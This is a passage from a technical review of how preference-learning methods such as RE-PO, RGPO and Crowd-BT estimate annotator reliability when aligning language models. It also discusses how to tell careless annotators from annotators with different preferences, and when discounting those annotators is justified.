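where d is the score of A minus the score of B. This is the flip formula with a separate flip rate, 1 − η, for each annotator. As with the consistency C in policy shaping, labels have no effect at η = 0.5 and count as evidence for the opposite preference below it. That recovers useful information from someone who misread the instructions and kept picking the worse item.

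Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators with an average reliability of 0.67, who gave 4,000 labels on 100 items. The plain Bradley-Terry model put 80% of pairs in the right order, and Crowd-BT 87%. On a real task, in which 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read, Crowd-BT raised accuracy only from 68% to 70%. These annotators were already fairly reliable, so there was less to correct.

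Crowd-BT learns one score per item. That suited the reading task, where each of 491 documents appeared in about 50 comparisons. Most responses in a language-model dataset appear only once, so their scores have to come from a model that generalises across responses.

### How RE-PO works

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model they are training as the source of the scores. Its margin m gives the probability σ(m) that the recorded label matches the true preference, before taking the annotator into account. Training then goes as follows:

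1. Start from a model that already follows instructions, and give every annotator the same reliability, such as 0.9.
2. For each comparison in a batch, calculate the probability that the recorded label is right: w = ησ(m) / [ησ(m) + (1 − η)σ(−m)], where η belongs to the annotator who gave the label.
3. Update the language model with the loss wL(m) + (1 − w)L(−m), where L is the DPO loss. A label with w = 1 has its ordinary DPO loss, and a label with w = 0 has the loss of its reverse.
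4. Set each annotator's η to the average w of that person's labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new model and the new reliabilities.

Averaging w over all of a person's labels after every update would be slow, so step 4 moves η a tenth of the way towards the average w of that person's labels in the current batch.

Step 2 is where the annotator's record matters. Suppose the model gives a recorded label a 30% chance of being the true preference. If the label came from an annotator with η = 0.95, then w = 0.285/(0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. If it came from an annotator with η = 0.6, then w = 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39%. The gradient weight is w − σ(m), so the same disagreement with the model has very different effects on training:

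| Method | Weight of the label if η = 0.95 | Weight of the label if η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mixture likelihood with the average reliability, 0.775 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| RE-PO | 0.59 | 0.09 |

A shared flip rate cuts the DPO weight of both labels by more than half. With individual reliabilities, the reliable annotator's label keeps most of its weight and the unreliable annotator's loses nearly all of it. A method that estimates each annotator's reliability can therefore discount unreliable annotators without weakening the signal from everyone, if its estimates of η are accurate.

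The estimates can separate quickly. The two annotators from earlier have reliabilities of 0.98 and 0.70, and both estimates start at 0.9. If every comparison has a true gap of 3 and the model has learned it correctly, the estimates, averaged over many labels, are 0.95 and 0.78 after the first update, 0.96 and 0.72 after the second, and 0.97 and 0.70 after the third.

Cao and colleagues prove that, if the model's probabilities are exactly right, these updates converge to the true reliability from any starting point between 0 and 1. With the model held fixed, the log-likelihood is a strictly concave function of η, so it has only one peak. The updates stop only at that peak, and they stop at the true reliability, so the peak must be at the true reliability. The proof requires the model to favour one response over the other in some comparisons, because when it gives both equal probability, w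 = η and the estimate doesn't change.

The model can memorise the labels, as it can with the methods that weight each comparison. Every w then approaches 1, and so does the estimated reliability of even a careless annotator. If the model instead starts out badly wrong, correct labels look like errors. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this second risk but saw no sign of it with the instruction-tuned models they used.

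### RE-PO with and without real annotators

Cao and colleagues evaluated the trained models mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the models' responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates corrected for response length.

| Training data | Reliabilities estimated | Base model | DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to UltraFeedback prompts | One for the whole dataset | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
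| Responses to UltraFeedback prompts | One for the whole dataset | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | One for each of 227 people | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | One for each of 227 people | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The largest gain, 7 points, came from data without annotator identities. Cao and colleagues treated all the labels in that data as coming from one virtual annotator. They argue that a pool of annotators can be represented by its average reliability. The average does capture the overall error rate, but it gives every label the same η, so the method can't favour one annotator's labels over another's.

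With one shared η, RE-PO is the mixture likelihood with a flip rate learned during training, and the gradients are identical because RE-PO recalculates w for every batch. These runs therefore compare the mixture likelihood with cDPO and rDPO, which the earlier tests did not do, and the results favour the mixture likelihood. Label smoothing reached 29.7% with Mistral and 41.3% with Llama 3, and rDPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%. With both base models, RE-PO also improved on the standard version of all four losses that Cao and colleagues tried, by 1.3 to 7 points.

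However, the 7-point gain depends on the settings. With Mistral, other starting values of η gave win rates of 30.9% to 31.4%, and other update speeds gave 30.1% to 33.4%. All of these exceed DPO's 28.5%, but the main experiments used the best-scoring settings, apparently chosen on the same benchmark.

MultiPref is a dataset of human preferences that records who gave each label, so RE-PO could estimate a reliability for each person. RE-PO gained 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama 3. With a different judge model, the gains were 2.7 and 4.1. This is good evidence that RE-PO helps with human labels, but it doesn't establish that knowing who gave each label helped, because Cao and colleagues did not also train on MultiPref with one shared reliability. A shared reliability had produced gains of 3.3 and 7 points on the other data, so it might have done as well here.

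The controlled experiments are better evidence about the estimates themselves. Cao and colleagues made copies of UltraFeedback, treated each copy as one annotator's work, and corrupted the labels at known rates. They took GPT-4o's labels as the truth. As they added noise to one of two copies, its estimated reliability fell with the true value, while the estimate for the clean copy stayed steady. But each simulated annotator had labelled a whole dataset, both had judged the same comparisons, and the added errors were random. Real annotators label far fewer comparisons, and their errors are less random.

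On MultiPref, most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. The tail persisted when Cao and colleagues raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99, so it reflected something in the labels. But the estimates near 1 moved even closer to 1 as the starting value rose. In theory the starting value shouldn't matter, so the labels had not fully determined these estimates by the end of training.

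### RGPO and repeated labels

RE-PO can work with one label per comparison because it uses the model's prediction in place of a second person's label. RGPO, introduced in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), is closer to Dawid and Skene's method. It estimates reliability before preference training, using only the agreement between people's labels on the same comparisons, so it needs several labels for each comparison.

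RGPO lets annotators answer A, B or tie. For each annotator, it estimates a 3 × 3 confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible true answer. The matrix can represent habits that a single η can't, such as calling a tie whenever a choice is difficult. EM estimates the matrices along with the most probable true answer to each comparison. RGPO drops comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie and trains on the rest.

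It also gives each remaining comparison a weight that depends on how far the annotators agreed. It takes the votes for A and B, weights them by reliability, and calculates their entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The comparison's loss is then multiplied by

½[tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1]

where λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1, so this step never comes close to removing a disputed comparison. Most of the correction has to come from the estimated answers.

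Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref with the real identities of its 227 annotators. With DPO, RGPO raised Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% and its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, from 43.7% to 46.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the win rate rose by only 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant, and the Arena-Hard score fell by 1.1 points. The gains were larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. For example, Qwen's win rate rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

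Huang and colleagues' other dataset, the version of HelpSteer2 that keeps disagreeing labels, doesn't identify annotators, so they used each label's position in the list instead. They treated all the first labels as coming from one annotator, all the second labels as coming from another, and so on up to six. About 1,000 people worked on HelpSteer2, so each of these proxies mixes labels from many people.

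The estimated reliabilities of the six proxies ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. Huang and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the proxies carry useful information, but any such information may not be about the annotators. If later positions were filled mainly when a comparison needed extra labels, the differences could reflect how hard those comparisons were.

With DPO, RGPO gained 3.0 points for Llama 3 and 2.1 for Qwen on this dataset, at least as much as on MultiPref. If it does as well without annotator identities, much of its benefit probably comes from something other than estimating each annotator's reliability. It may come from removing close calls. On MultiPref, averaging the votes gave a tie for 12% of comparisons, and RGPO's estimates gave a tie for 29%. Huang and colleagues tried removing the comparisons that annotators had marked as least confident, which raised the win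 rate by only 0.5 points, to 36.1%. Simple filtering is therefore a less likely explanation, but a better filter could still explain the gain. Running the same estimation with one confusion matrix for all annotators would be a more direct test.

RE-PO and RGPO also gave the same 227 people different reliability scores. RE-PO's were mostly close to 1, but RGPO's averaged 0.65. The two scores measure different things. RE-PO treats disagreement between careful annotators as normal on close calls, so it doesn't lower their scores for it. RGPO assumes one true answer for each comparison and averages an annotator's accuracy over three possible answers, so random guessing would score 0.33. A cut-off such as "drop everyone below 0.7" would mean something quite different in each method.

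### Errors everywhere or errors on close calls

The flip form assumes that an annotator is as likely to misjudge an obvious comparison as a difficult one. In the scaled form, σ(αd), an annotator with low sensitivity α has trouble seeing small differences but still gets the obvious comparisons right.

The table compares an annotator with η = 0.7 and one with α = 0.4.

| Score gap | Chance of choosing the worse response, flip form (η = 0.7) | Same, scaled form (α = 0.4) |
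|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 40% |
| 2 | 35% | 31% |
| 4 | 31% | 17% |
| 6 | 30% | 8% |

When a label contradicts the model's prediction by a margin of 6, its gradient weight is 0.003 under the flip form and 0.37 under the scaled form. In the scaled form, a low α reduces the influence of all the annotator's labels, but the least plausible ones still have the most influence. That is appropriate if the annotator would get obvious comparisons right, because a contradiction then suggests that the model is wrong, but not if the annotator sometimes clicks without reading.

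There isn't much evidence about which form describes people better. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found that sensitivity varied sixfold between people in a dataset of perceptual judgements, which is consistent with the scaled form. On the reading-difficulty data of Chen and colleagues, the plain model ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly, a scaled model 68.6% and the flip form 69.8%. Annotators probably make both kinds of error, but a model with both an η and an α for each person would need many more labels, including plenty on obvious comparisons.

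Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the scaled form with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM, which needs no comparisons with known answers. Its update for an annotator's sensitivity is

α = Σd / (2Σκd²)

where each d is the current score gap in favour of the item the annotator chose, and κ is a positive number, at most 1/4, that the algorithm recalculates for each comparison. If the annotator usually chooses the higher-scoring item, most of the gaps are positive and so is α. Random choices make the gaps cancel, leaving α near zero, and consistently reversed choices make it negative.

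In the scaled form, unlike the flip form, the labels can't determine the overall scale of the scores, because doubling every score and halving every sensitivity α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. BoRaEM sets the scale by rescaling the scores to a standard size after each round and adjusting the sensitivities to match.

Sensitivity can also depend on the comparison. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a serious factual error may be much worse than the other response, but annotators who don't check the fact will split almost evenly. The labels depend only on the product of attention and the true gap, so collecting more of them can't separate the two cases. In one of Xing's examples, the majority prefers the better item in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model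 ranks the second-best item first because people notice some differences much more readily than others. A single reliability for each annotator can't correct this. Recording response times might help, since in the perceptual data they carried information about the size of the gap that the labels lacked.

### Reversed annotators and the need for a reliable majority

An annotator who consistently prefers the worse response is more useful than one who answers at random, because a method can reverse the labels. Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust-PBRL to do this. It learns one shared reward model and a value α for each annotator. This value ends up positive for reliable annotators, near zero for random ones and negative for those who consistently prefer the worse response.

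Allowing reversals creates another ambiguity. If you change the sign of every score and every α, all the probabilities stay the same. The same happens in the flip form if you reverse the scores and replace each η with 1 − η. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most annotators are reliable and a few are reversed, or most are reversed and a few are reliable. A method that picks the wrong explanation trains a model to do the opposite of what people want.

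TriTrust-PBRL starts with every score gap at zero and equal trust in all annotators, so the first update follows whichever side has more annotators. Later updates reinforce that direction. Hosseini and colleagues compared this starting point with a large random starting reward, using four simulated annotators and 200 runs for each mixture of annotators. The table shows how often the learned reward had the correct direction.

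| Annotators | Gaps start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten annotators, TriTrust-PBRL found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and it failed when reversed annotators were in the majority. Random annotators made little difference unless the other two groups were almost equal in size.

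Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents on simulated control tasks, with programs as annotators. In a robot-arm task with one reversed annotator out of four, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. The same learning algorithm without trust values almost never succeeded. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the agent scored 533 when two annotators were reliable, two were random and one was reversed. It scored 263 when a third random annotator replaced the reversed one.

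On the walking task, the flip form learned more slowly than TriTrust-PBRL. Its score levelled off at about 850, against 950 for TriTrust-PBRL, then dropped to roughly 700 near the end of training. This is little evidence of which form suits human annotators better, because the test included only perfectly reliable, random and perfectly reversed annotators, for whom the two forms give exactly the same probabilities. The difference in scores must come from how the two methods train. TriTrust-PBRL has an extra weight that reduces the influence of low-trust annotators faster, and without it the score levelled off at about 550. None of these experiments involved language models or human labels.

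A language model has an advantage here because it can distinguish good answers from bad ones to some extent before training on any labels. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses this advantage, although for questions with a fixed list of answers rather than for preferences. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess, with a separate mixing weight for each annotator. With two possible answers, this is the flip form with η restricted to at least 0.5.

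In one test on two-choice questions about everyday physics, one simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on these labels taught the largest model the reversed answers, so its accuracy was 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With REALM it reached 76%, close to the 78% from training on the true answers. The model's prior knowledge probably outweighed the wrong labels from the two unreliable annotators.

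REALM's reliability estimates were poor in the two-choice tests. An annotator who is right 90% of the time should have a mixing weight of 0.8, but REALM estimated 0.28 with this group of annotators. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that reliability is hard to identify when there are only two options. Preference comparisons without ties have only two, so the estimated reliabilities may be inaccurate even when training produces a better model.

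A few comparisons with known answers can show more safely whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong. Chen and colleagues simulated annotators with an average reliability of 0.33. Crowd-BT put only 11% of pairs in the right order when it started with every annotator rated as perfectly reliable, but 90% when it started from each annotator's accuracy on five known pairs.

### What the data must contain

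The dataset has to store a stable identifier for each annotator. A random code is enough, since these methods use no other information about the person. Many public datasets leave out these identifiers, and position in a list is a poor substitute.

Estimating reliability also requires enough labels from each annotator. With 50 checked comparisons and a true reliability of 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.06, so an annotator who scores 80% could plausibly have a reliability from 0.69 to 0.91. Unchecked labels carry less information, because a label that contradicts the preference model's prediction may only mean that the comparison was close. If careful annotators would split 84 to 16 on every comparison, the same precision takes about 140 unchecked labels, even with a perfect model.

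Reliability estimates based on few labels can be too high or too low. In the reading-difficulty task, each person gave about 20 labels, and Crowd-BT estimated that roughly half of the annotators were perfect. More probably, they hadn't labelled enough to reveal their mistakes. On MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that RGPO gave its lowest scores mainly to people with very few labels.

RE-PO's batch updates limit the precision further. If an annotator has about one label in each batch and each update moves η a tenth of the way to the new estimate, η is about as precise as an average of 19 labels, no matter how many the annotator has given. A slower update would average over more labels, but η would take longer to move away from its starting value. For a dataset with many annotators, it would make sense to recalculate every η from all of the annotator's labels at the end of each pass.

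Annotators should share some comparisons, or at least the same kinds of comparison. If one person labels only difficult medical questions and another only greetings, the first will look less reliable. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if shared comparisons link all the annotators, and the responses are linked in the same way, the scaled form has a unique solution, apart from the overall scale and sign and a constant added to every score. Their own experiments worked with separate comparisons for every annotator, connected only by the shared reward model, but the proof doesn't cover that case. Randomly assigning comparisons and giving some of them to several people would provide the link at modest cost.

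Collecting more labels per pair isn't always better. Chen and colleagues simulated 4,000 labels spread in different ways over pairs of 100 items. Crowd-BT ordered up to 96% of item pairs correctly with one label on each of 4,000 pairs, 89% with ten labels on each of 400, and 81% with twenty on each of 200. In all three cases, the estimated reliabilities had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the true values. Single labels were informative because each item appeared in many comparisons. RGPO couldn't use the first arrangement, which had only one label per pair.

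The errors also have to be independent. If two annotators always pick the longer response and a third reads carefully, the first two will agree with each other and the third will look unreliable. These methods also can't distinguish a minority with different preferences from a group that makes mistakes.

Finally, the annotators have to differ in reliability. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on comments that crowd workers had marked as personal attacks or not, using labels from only the 150 workers who agreed least with the correct answers and the 150 who agreed most. With one label per comment, REALM raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. It made almost no difference on comments labelled for emotion by trained annotators of similar quality. A team whose annotators have all passed careful screening may therefore gain little.

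### Shrinking estimates towards the group mean

When some annotators have few labels, their estimates should move towards the group average. The standard formula is

adjusted estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group mean, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true reliability between annotators and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. Suppose reliabilities in a group have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 checked comparisons right has an ω of 0.44, which gives an adjusted reliability of 0.74. Someone who gets 60 out of 100 right has an ω of 0.89 and an adjusted reliability of 0.63. The same score of 60% leads to a much heavier discount when there is enough evidence for it.

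Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies this formula to the way people use a rating scale. The data are the 0–100 ratings in PRISM. After training one reward model for everyone, PEBS fits a line for each of 1,394 annotators:

rating = slope × reward + offset

It then shrinks each slope and offset towards the average. The offset is how generously a person rates overall, and it cancels when the same person compares two responses. The slope converts differences in reward into differences in rating, so it resembles α in the scaled form.

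A single line for the whole group predicted held-out ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced this to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6% over the group line. Most of the gain came from giving each person a separate line, and shrinkage added a little more. Part of the gain was unrelated to response quality, because adjusting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards.

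PEBS multiplies all of an annotator's rewards by the same slope and adds the same offset, so the responses stay in their original order whenever the slope is positive. Only one of the 1,394 annotators had a negative slope after shrinkage, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without PEBS. PEBS can still affect later training that uses the size of the rewards, but it can't repair a ranking that the reward model learned from unreliable labels. That requires including the reliabilities in the training loss, as RE-PO does. Shrinking each η before step 2 would keep a few unlucky labels from removing the influence of an annotator who is probably as careful as the rest.

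## Telling an unreliable annotator from one with different preferences

The methods for estimating an annotator's reliability η assume that all annotators share one true preference on each comparison. If some annotators want shorter answers or fewer refusals than most people, these methods will count their honest choices as errors and give them less weight.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on two datasets that kept each annotator's label. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four labels each, and the full version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a comparison as divided if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of the preferences was more than slight. This was true of 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

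These shares alone don't show that people want different things. If every comparison had an obvious answer and annotators each flipped 12% of labels at random, four annotators would still be divided on 40% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by reading the divided comparisons and sorting them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. The table shows the most common causes.

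| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| An error in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual taste, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of them. In one example, the prompt was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses had 356 and 53 words. It would be odd to call a preference for either one a mistake.

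This is plausible, but their method can't measure a flip rate, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, which doesn't show misclicks. If someone clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, the disagreement would still look like one about length. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, not misclicks. Some annotators missed these mistakes or minded them less than others did.

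Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts using MultiPref, which has two labels from each group for every comparison. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the pairs chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. If every comparison had an obvious winner, random errors would produce that result only at a flip rate of about 18%, and a flip rate of 10% would give 2.4%. However, close calls could explain much of the difference, and two experts judging the same comparison disagreed half the time.

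Some annotators disagree because they understand the instructions differently, not because of carelessness or taste. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the misunderstanding. The remedy is clearer instructions, since modelling each annotator separately would preserve the misunderstanding.

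In the same study, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, and the majority verdict changed on 18.6% of prompts. The removed annotators had tended to give lower harm ratings, so a team that filtered its data this way would make its model stricter, perhaps without intending to.

### A careful annotator who looks careless

Suppose an annotator records their own preference correctly 95% of the time but truly differs from the majority on 30% of comparisons. Their label matches the majority's preference if they share it and record it correctly, or if they differ and make a mistake:

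0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

Suppose a careful annotator makes errors 5% of the time and shares the majority's preference on 70% of comparisons but has the opposite preference on the rest. Their labels match the majority's preferences 68% of the time, as do those of an annotator who shares all the majority's preferences but makes random errors 32% of the time. A method that takes the majority's preference as the truth will therefore give both annotators a reliability, η, of 0.68. The weight of each label, log(η/(1 − η)), is 0.75 at that reliability, compared with 2.9 at 0.95, so the careful annotator loses about three quarters of their influence, even on the comparisons where they share the majority's preference.

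The method is also wrong about most of the labels it treats as errors. This annotator disagrees with the majority on 32% of all comparisons, but on 28.5% of all comparisons they disagree because they are correctly recording a different preference, so real preferences make up 89% of the supposed errors. RE-PO, which estimates reliability during DPO training, would give a label from this annotator only a 10% chance of being right if it contradicted the model by a margin of 3.

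### Testing whether low-scoring annotators agree with each other

An annotator's low agreement with the majority could reflect either errors or different preferences. Measuring how often low-agreement annotators agree with each other can distinguish the two. Two annotators who share the same minority preferences and each make random errors 5% of the time agree when both are correct or both make an error, which happens about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Two annotators who share the majority's preferences but each make random errors 32% of the time agree only about 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²).

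The test works only if the careful annotators share their unusual preferences. If each differs from the majority on an unrelated 30% of comparisons, they will agree with each other no more often than random annotators do. Showing each person the same comparisons twice can still identify the careful ones. The table gives the expected agreement on clear-cut comparisons, assuming people don't remember their earlier answers.

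| Who gives the two labels | Careful, shared minority preferences | Careful, individual tastes | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator and a majority annotator who errs 5% of the time | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Two annotators of this kind | 90% | 56% | 56% |
| The same annotator twice | 90% | 90% | 56% |

The test needs little data when comparisons are clear-cut. If both people labelled the same 30 comparisons, two random annotators would agree on 23 or more only about 2% of the time, and two careful annotators with shared preferences would agree on fewer than 23 less than 1% of the time. The test needs many more shared comparisons when the choices are close. If like-minded, careful annotators would split 89 to 11 on every comparison, for example, the expected agreement rates are 74% and 54%.

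When annotators who depart from the majority agree closely with one another, their departures are systematic but not necessarily legitimate. Two people who always pick the longer response, or who misread the instructions in the same way, will also agree with each other. To tell the difference, someone has to read the comparisons on which the group departs from the majority, or ask its members for their reasons.

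Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous labels can't distinguish annotator error from differences in preference, however many labels there are. If 70% of annotators prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and everyone makes errors 5% of the time, 68% of the labels favour A. The same share would favour A if everyone preferred A and made errors 32% of the time. In both cases, two labels from different people disagree 44% of the time. Having the same person label the pair twice can distinguish the cases, because the two labels disagree 9.5% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

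Saravanan and colleagues show that the difference between these two disagreement rates is always τ/2, where τ measures lasting disagreement between people. It is the variance across people of each person's average answer over many repetitions, counting a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Here τ is 0.68 if people have different preferences and 0 if they only make errors. They also show that forcing annotators to choose can hide those with no preference, who can be identified only if annotators are allowed to decline.

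Their simulations used 512 anonymous labels for every comparison, plus up to 64 pairs of repeated labels, far more than ordinary preference datasets contain. But a team can average both disagreement rates over many comparisons, using the shared and repeated questions it already needs for measuring errors. This gives an estimate of the average lasting disagreement in the dataset, but doesn't show which comparisons it affects. The estimate will be too high if annotators remember their earlier answers.

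*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) is the nearest published test of finding minority groups from how much annotators agree with each other. It had 15 simulated users judge clips of a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The method computes the covariance between each pair of users' labels, then takes the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which gives one weight per user. With clips from early in the robot's training, these weights separated the two groups. In a larger test with 110 majority and 40 minority users, a clustering algorithm found both groups from the weights, and combining labels within each group gave error rates of 0% and about 1%.

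The method found only one group when given clips from later in training. By then the robot's best runs were both fast and high, so the two groups chose the same clips. A test for minority preferences therefore needs comparisons on which those preferences conflict with the majority's. Every simulated user also labelled every comparison, which is rarely practical in real projects.

One weight per person would also be a poor guide in the 30% example. Alongside 11 majority annotators, four minority annotators would each get 56% of a majority annotator's weight, and four random annotators would each get 43%. Agreement rates within the low-weight group differ much more, at 90% for minority annotators and 56% for random ones.

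How annotators read may also help distinguish unreliable annotators from those with different preferences. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that, in its dataset, annotators who re-read text tended to agree more with others, while long or looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. Reading less of a response was not associated with disagreement, so skimming is weak evidence that a dissenting label is careless.

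### When it is justified to discount someone

Even a perfect test would not settle whether the minority's preferences should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that this depends on the annotators' role. They may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may be providing evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to help decide how the system behaves, as representatives of the people it affects.

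| Role of the annotators | What a label is judged against | Is disagreement a reason to discount someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | What the designers would choose | Yes, if the disagreement is with the designers |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Yes, if the person is less accurate |
| Evidence about a community's views | The range of views in the community | No |
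| Authority | No outside standard | No |

If the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgement, it doesn't matter whether someone departs from it through carelessness or sincere disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues took this position openly when they wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This position justifies measuring reliability against the designers' choices, but it justifies measuring against the majority of annotators only if the majority usually agrees with the designers.

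For factual questions, the reliability η has the meaning the flip model gives it. It still shouldn't be estimated from agreement with the majority alone, because an annotator who disagrees with the majority on 30% of comparisons may be the only one who checks the facts.

When annotators represent a community or have a say in their own right, discounting their labels because they disagree with others removes the views they were recruited to contribute. Correcting misclicks is still justified, because a misclick doesn't reflect the annotator's view, but the error rate has to be measured against that annotator's own preferences.

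Coyne suggests giving annotators different roles for different questions. Their judgments are evidence about a fact when they assess whether a medication dose is correct, and about community standards when they assess whether a song lyric is offensive. A company can reasonably choose its model's tone, but Coyne argues that representatives of the public should decide how the model handles political controversies.

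One objection to giving annotators authority is that the company hires them, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their labels. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies that bind them, as governments do with independent agencies. However, the annotators would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and in few existing datasets are they. One argument for leaving decisions with the designers is that it is then clear who is responsible for any harm, but this means a few people decide for everyone else.

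### The case for a single score

Researchers can model a single latent preference for all annotators without believing that all annotators share it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, describe the latent preference in RGPO as a statistical estimator that combines conflicting labels. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make the best argument for this view in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, where they work out, without assuming that true scores exist, what Bradley-Terry training learns.

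Let ω be the share of labels that would favour response A over B, and p the probability predicted by the model. Apart from a constant, the expected training loss is proportional to the average over comparisons of

ω log(ω/p) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the vote and the prediction, and it is smallest when p = ω. If 70% of labels favour A, the best prediction is 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.85. The score then summarises the whole vote, including the 30% of labels that favour B.

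This is a good defence of ordinary Bradley-Terry training, but it supports a flip correction only if the flip rate counts errors alone. In the earlier comparison, 70% of people prefer A and 68% of the labels favour it. The mixture likelihood is highest when the model's probability for A is (0.68 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.05, the real error rate, this is 0.70, the true share. With ε = 0.32, the rate at which labels depart from the majority's preference, it is 1, as if everyone preferred A.

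Some patterns of votes also fit no set of scores. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair.

Reward models may not learn the vote shares even when their scores could represent them. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the majority labels from MultiPref. On new comparisons, it gave the response it favoured an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.80 when they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model became less confident overall, but its confidence still did not distinguish divided comparisons from those where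 annotators agreed.

Another objection is that choosing one winner discards responses that most people would also accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the people judging them. Chua and colleagues give the example of the country's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

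The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two responses with majority support. The study does show that a response judged worse is often still acceptable, which a forced choice can't record, but it doesn't show that coherent cultural groups supported the extra responses.

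### Alternatives to discounting dissenters

One alternative is to keep the distribution of labels instead of reducing it to a winner. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that training on binary choices misses the wider preferences of users. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a mean and a variance for each response, so that a large variance marks a response people judge differently. Given one comparison that divided annotators and one with high agreement, these models ranked the first as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, where chance is 50%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on all the labels did so 44% and 49% of the time. The two kinds of model were equally accurate at predicting which response annotators chose.

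These scores are high enough to help choose which comparisons to review, but too low for removing comparisons automatically. The predicted variance also mixes careless labels with real differences in preference, so it doesn't replace repeated questions.

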